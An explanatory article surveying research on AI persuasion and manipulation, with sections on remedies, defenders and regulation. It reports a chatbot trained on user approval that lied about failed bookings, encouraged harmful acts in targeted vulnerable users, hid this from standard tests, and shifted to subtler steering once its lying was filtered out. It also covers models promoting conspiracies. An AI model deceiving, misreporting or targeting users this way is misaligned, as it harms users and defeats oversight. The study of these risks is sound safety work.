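Developers can skip forecasts and train a chatbot on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training, on the approval of simulated users. Other models played the users and rated the replies.

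| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
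| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Not every real user would approve of being encouraged to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them, encouraged them to do harmful things, and gave everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, these users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them without such hints. The chatbot had in effect learned to predict who would approve, although nobody had trained it to make predictions.

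This kind of targeting is hard to notice. A tester who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and would need to read about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the targeting chatbot and the original.

Two remedies also had limited success. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and this is harder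 to detect than lying.

The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real users give it. Some evidence suggests that real users do respond to unhealthy messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. They also tended to go on longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These correlations don't show that the messages prolonged the conversations, since a devoted user may both invite such messages and keep talking. Even so, a company that rewarded long conversations would also be rewarding these messages.

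### Training on a simulated audience

A model can also learn from predicted reactions if another model plays the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played 20 people who chose between two versions of each text, and training favoured the version that most of them preferred.

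In one case, the trained Llama model's skill carried over to real people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A better simulation of human reactions might therefore be dangerous even if nobody used it to choose individual messages, because models could use it to practice persuasion without limit.

The training also made the texts less honest in most cases, despite instructions to stick to the facts. El and Zou trained two models, Qwen and Llama, with two methods and used five measures of harmful content. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the original models. The headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 posts tested. With the same training method, disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Many of the other changes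 were small. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is three or four more pitches and could easily be chance.

A model can produce some manipulative text without either kind of training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that models can learn manipulation by imitation, since novels and other texts in their training data contain many examples, and developers would struggle to filter them all out.

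### How persuasive are current models?

Older models were about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that the models and people differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. That is half a point on a 100-point scale if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. But the results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model or situation. The studies, collected up to May 2025, used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several tested single messages of fewer than 200 words.

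Newer models do better in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The experts could choose their subjects and prepare in advance, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

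*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. In one of its studies, which compared four models, Claude Sonnet 4 generally had the largest effect and Grok 4 usually the smallest. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 shifted the share of people on one side of the issue by about 12 percentage points, and Grok 4 by about 13. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that two earlier large studies found shifts of roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale for political issues, but smaller and less consistent shifts for candidates.

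The evidence suggests that these models persuade people mainly by supplying information rather than through insight into each person's weaknesses, so better prediction of human reactions may not make them much more dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it could produce quickly. After coaching, human experts matched an AI limited to human speed and message length. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* describes an experiment with voters in three countries in which facts and evidence were central to the effect and personalisation was largely dispensable. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that neither customised messages nor longer dialogue did better than a single basic argument.

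AI can also persuade people with false information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. Training a model on such ratings would therefore favour the misleading conversations.

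### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Models use persuasive techniques even when nobody tells them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models about marketing, politics, mental health and requests for simple explanations. The models used at least one technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies on Reddit to the same questions.

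The most common technique was a logical argument, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones, and giving reasons is not manipulation. The models' replies also tend to be long, which leaves more room for at least one technique. People relied more than the models on negative emotions and personal stories, and only people used threats. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques but did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

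Telling the models to be persuasive had a more worrying effect. The share of replies that encouraged people to reflect on the question fell by about 18 percentage points, to under 4%, while selective framing of facts became much more common. A model with a hidden aim might likewise stop helping people think for themselves while still sounding reasonable.

AI persuasion has had large effects in experiments but no visible effects in public life so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to this technology, and that there is no evidence that it works outside studies. One likely reason is that participants in an experiment agree to spend several minutes talking about politics with a chatbot, while most voters would never start the conversation. The lack of evidence is less reassuring for people who already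 ask chatbots for advice, because quiet influence on them would be harder to see.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Attackers arguably gain more than defenders because they need to succeed only occasionally. A fraudster who sends 10,000 messages profits if a few people fall for them and loses almost nothing on the rest, while a defender has to stop nearly all of them without blocking honest messages. If predicted and actual harm correlate at 0.5, an overseer who checks the fifth of outputs predicted to be most harmful would still miss more than half of the most harmful fifth. Attackers can also change their messages after seeing what the defender blocks, much as a chatbot in an experiment by Williams and colleagues switched from lying to subtler steering.

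Good predictions of how people will react are more useful to defenders than to attackers, because attackers can watch what people do. A fraudster can send each of two versions of a message to 5,000 people and count the replies. A defender cannot ethically expose thousands of people to a scam to find out how harmful it is.

Defenders can also use forecasts to limit what attackers gain from theirs. Suppose an attacker and a messaging service make the same forecasts, which have a correlation of 0.5 with messages' actual effects, and the service blocks the quarter of messages with the highest predicted effect. An attacker who writes 16 messages then has to use the one ranked fifth by the forecasts instead of the one ranked first, and the expected gain falls from 0.88 to 0.29 standard deviations. Writing 1,000 messages would raise it only to about 0.34. An attacker with different or better forecasts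 could still find strong messages the service missed, and the service would block some harmless ones.

Warnings may protect people from manipulation without blocking any of the AI's replies. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with an AI that was trying to change their beliefs about one of eight topics. Without warnings, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation, their beliefs moved only 3.3 points. Designers would have to choose carefully what to flag, though, because warnings about every persuasive technique would appear on almost every reply, and people would soon ignore them or start to distrust good advice.

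Developers have another advantage over attackers who use their models, because they decide what the models will do. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Correcting the false claims afterwards also reversed the effect. But an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately can remove such an instruction and train the model not to refuse.

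Better forecasts probably help defenders more than attackers where a company controls the model and checks its outputs, and help attackers more where nobody does. Neither side gains much until the forecasts improve, since two of the four models tested on real changes in belief did no better than assuming that beliefs would stay the same.

### Rules and tests

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

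A customer who buys iron tablets she doesn't need has probably not suffered significant harm, so the pharmacy's chatbot might be legal. A chatbot that encouraged a vulnerable user to take drugs would be much more likely to break the law. The Act applies whether a system is meant to distort people's behaviour or just does so, which matters for chatbots that learn manipulation from users' approval. It is less clear how far the word "purposefully" protects a company that never intended manipulation. A regulator would also have to show what people would have decided without the chatbot's influence. The best evidence would be a comparison group, as it is for testing whether a chart misleads.

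AI companies have disagreed about whether to treat manipulation as a severe risk that needs its own tests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk through its rules for models and users. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

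Tests that only look for manipulative language would miss much of the danger. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to their 1,035 conversations. The scores correlated weakly, if at all, with how far people's beliefs had moved (−0.05 to 0.14), and the highest correlation came from a simple rating of overall persuasiveness. To find out whether its chatbot manipulates people, a company therefore has to measure users' beliefs and decisions and compare them with those of people who used a version without the hidden aim or the training on approval. It also has to include enough susceptible users, because a chatbot that targets 2% of people will look harmless in an average over everyone.
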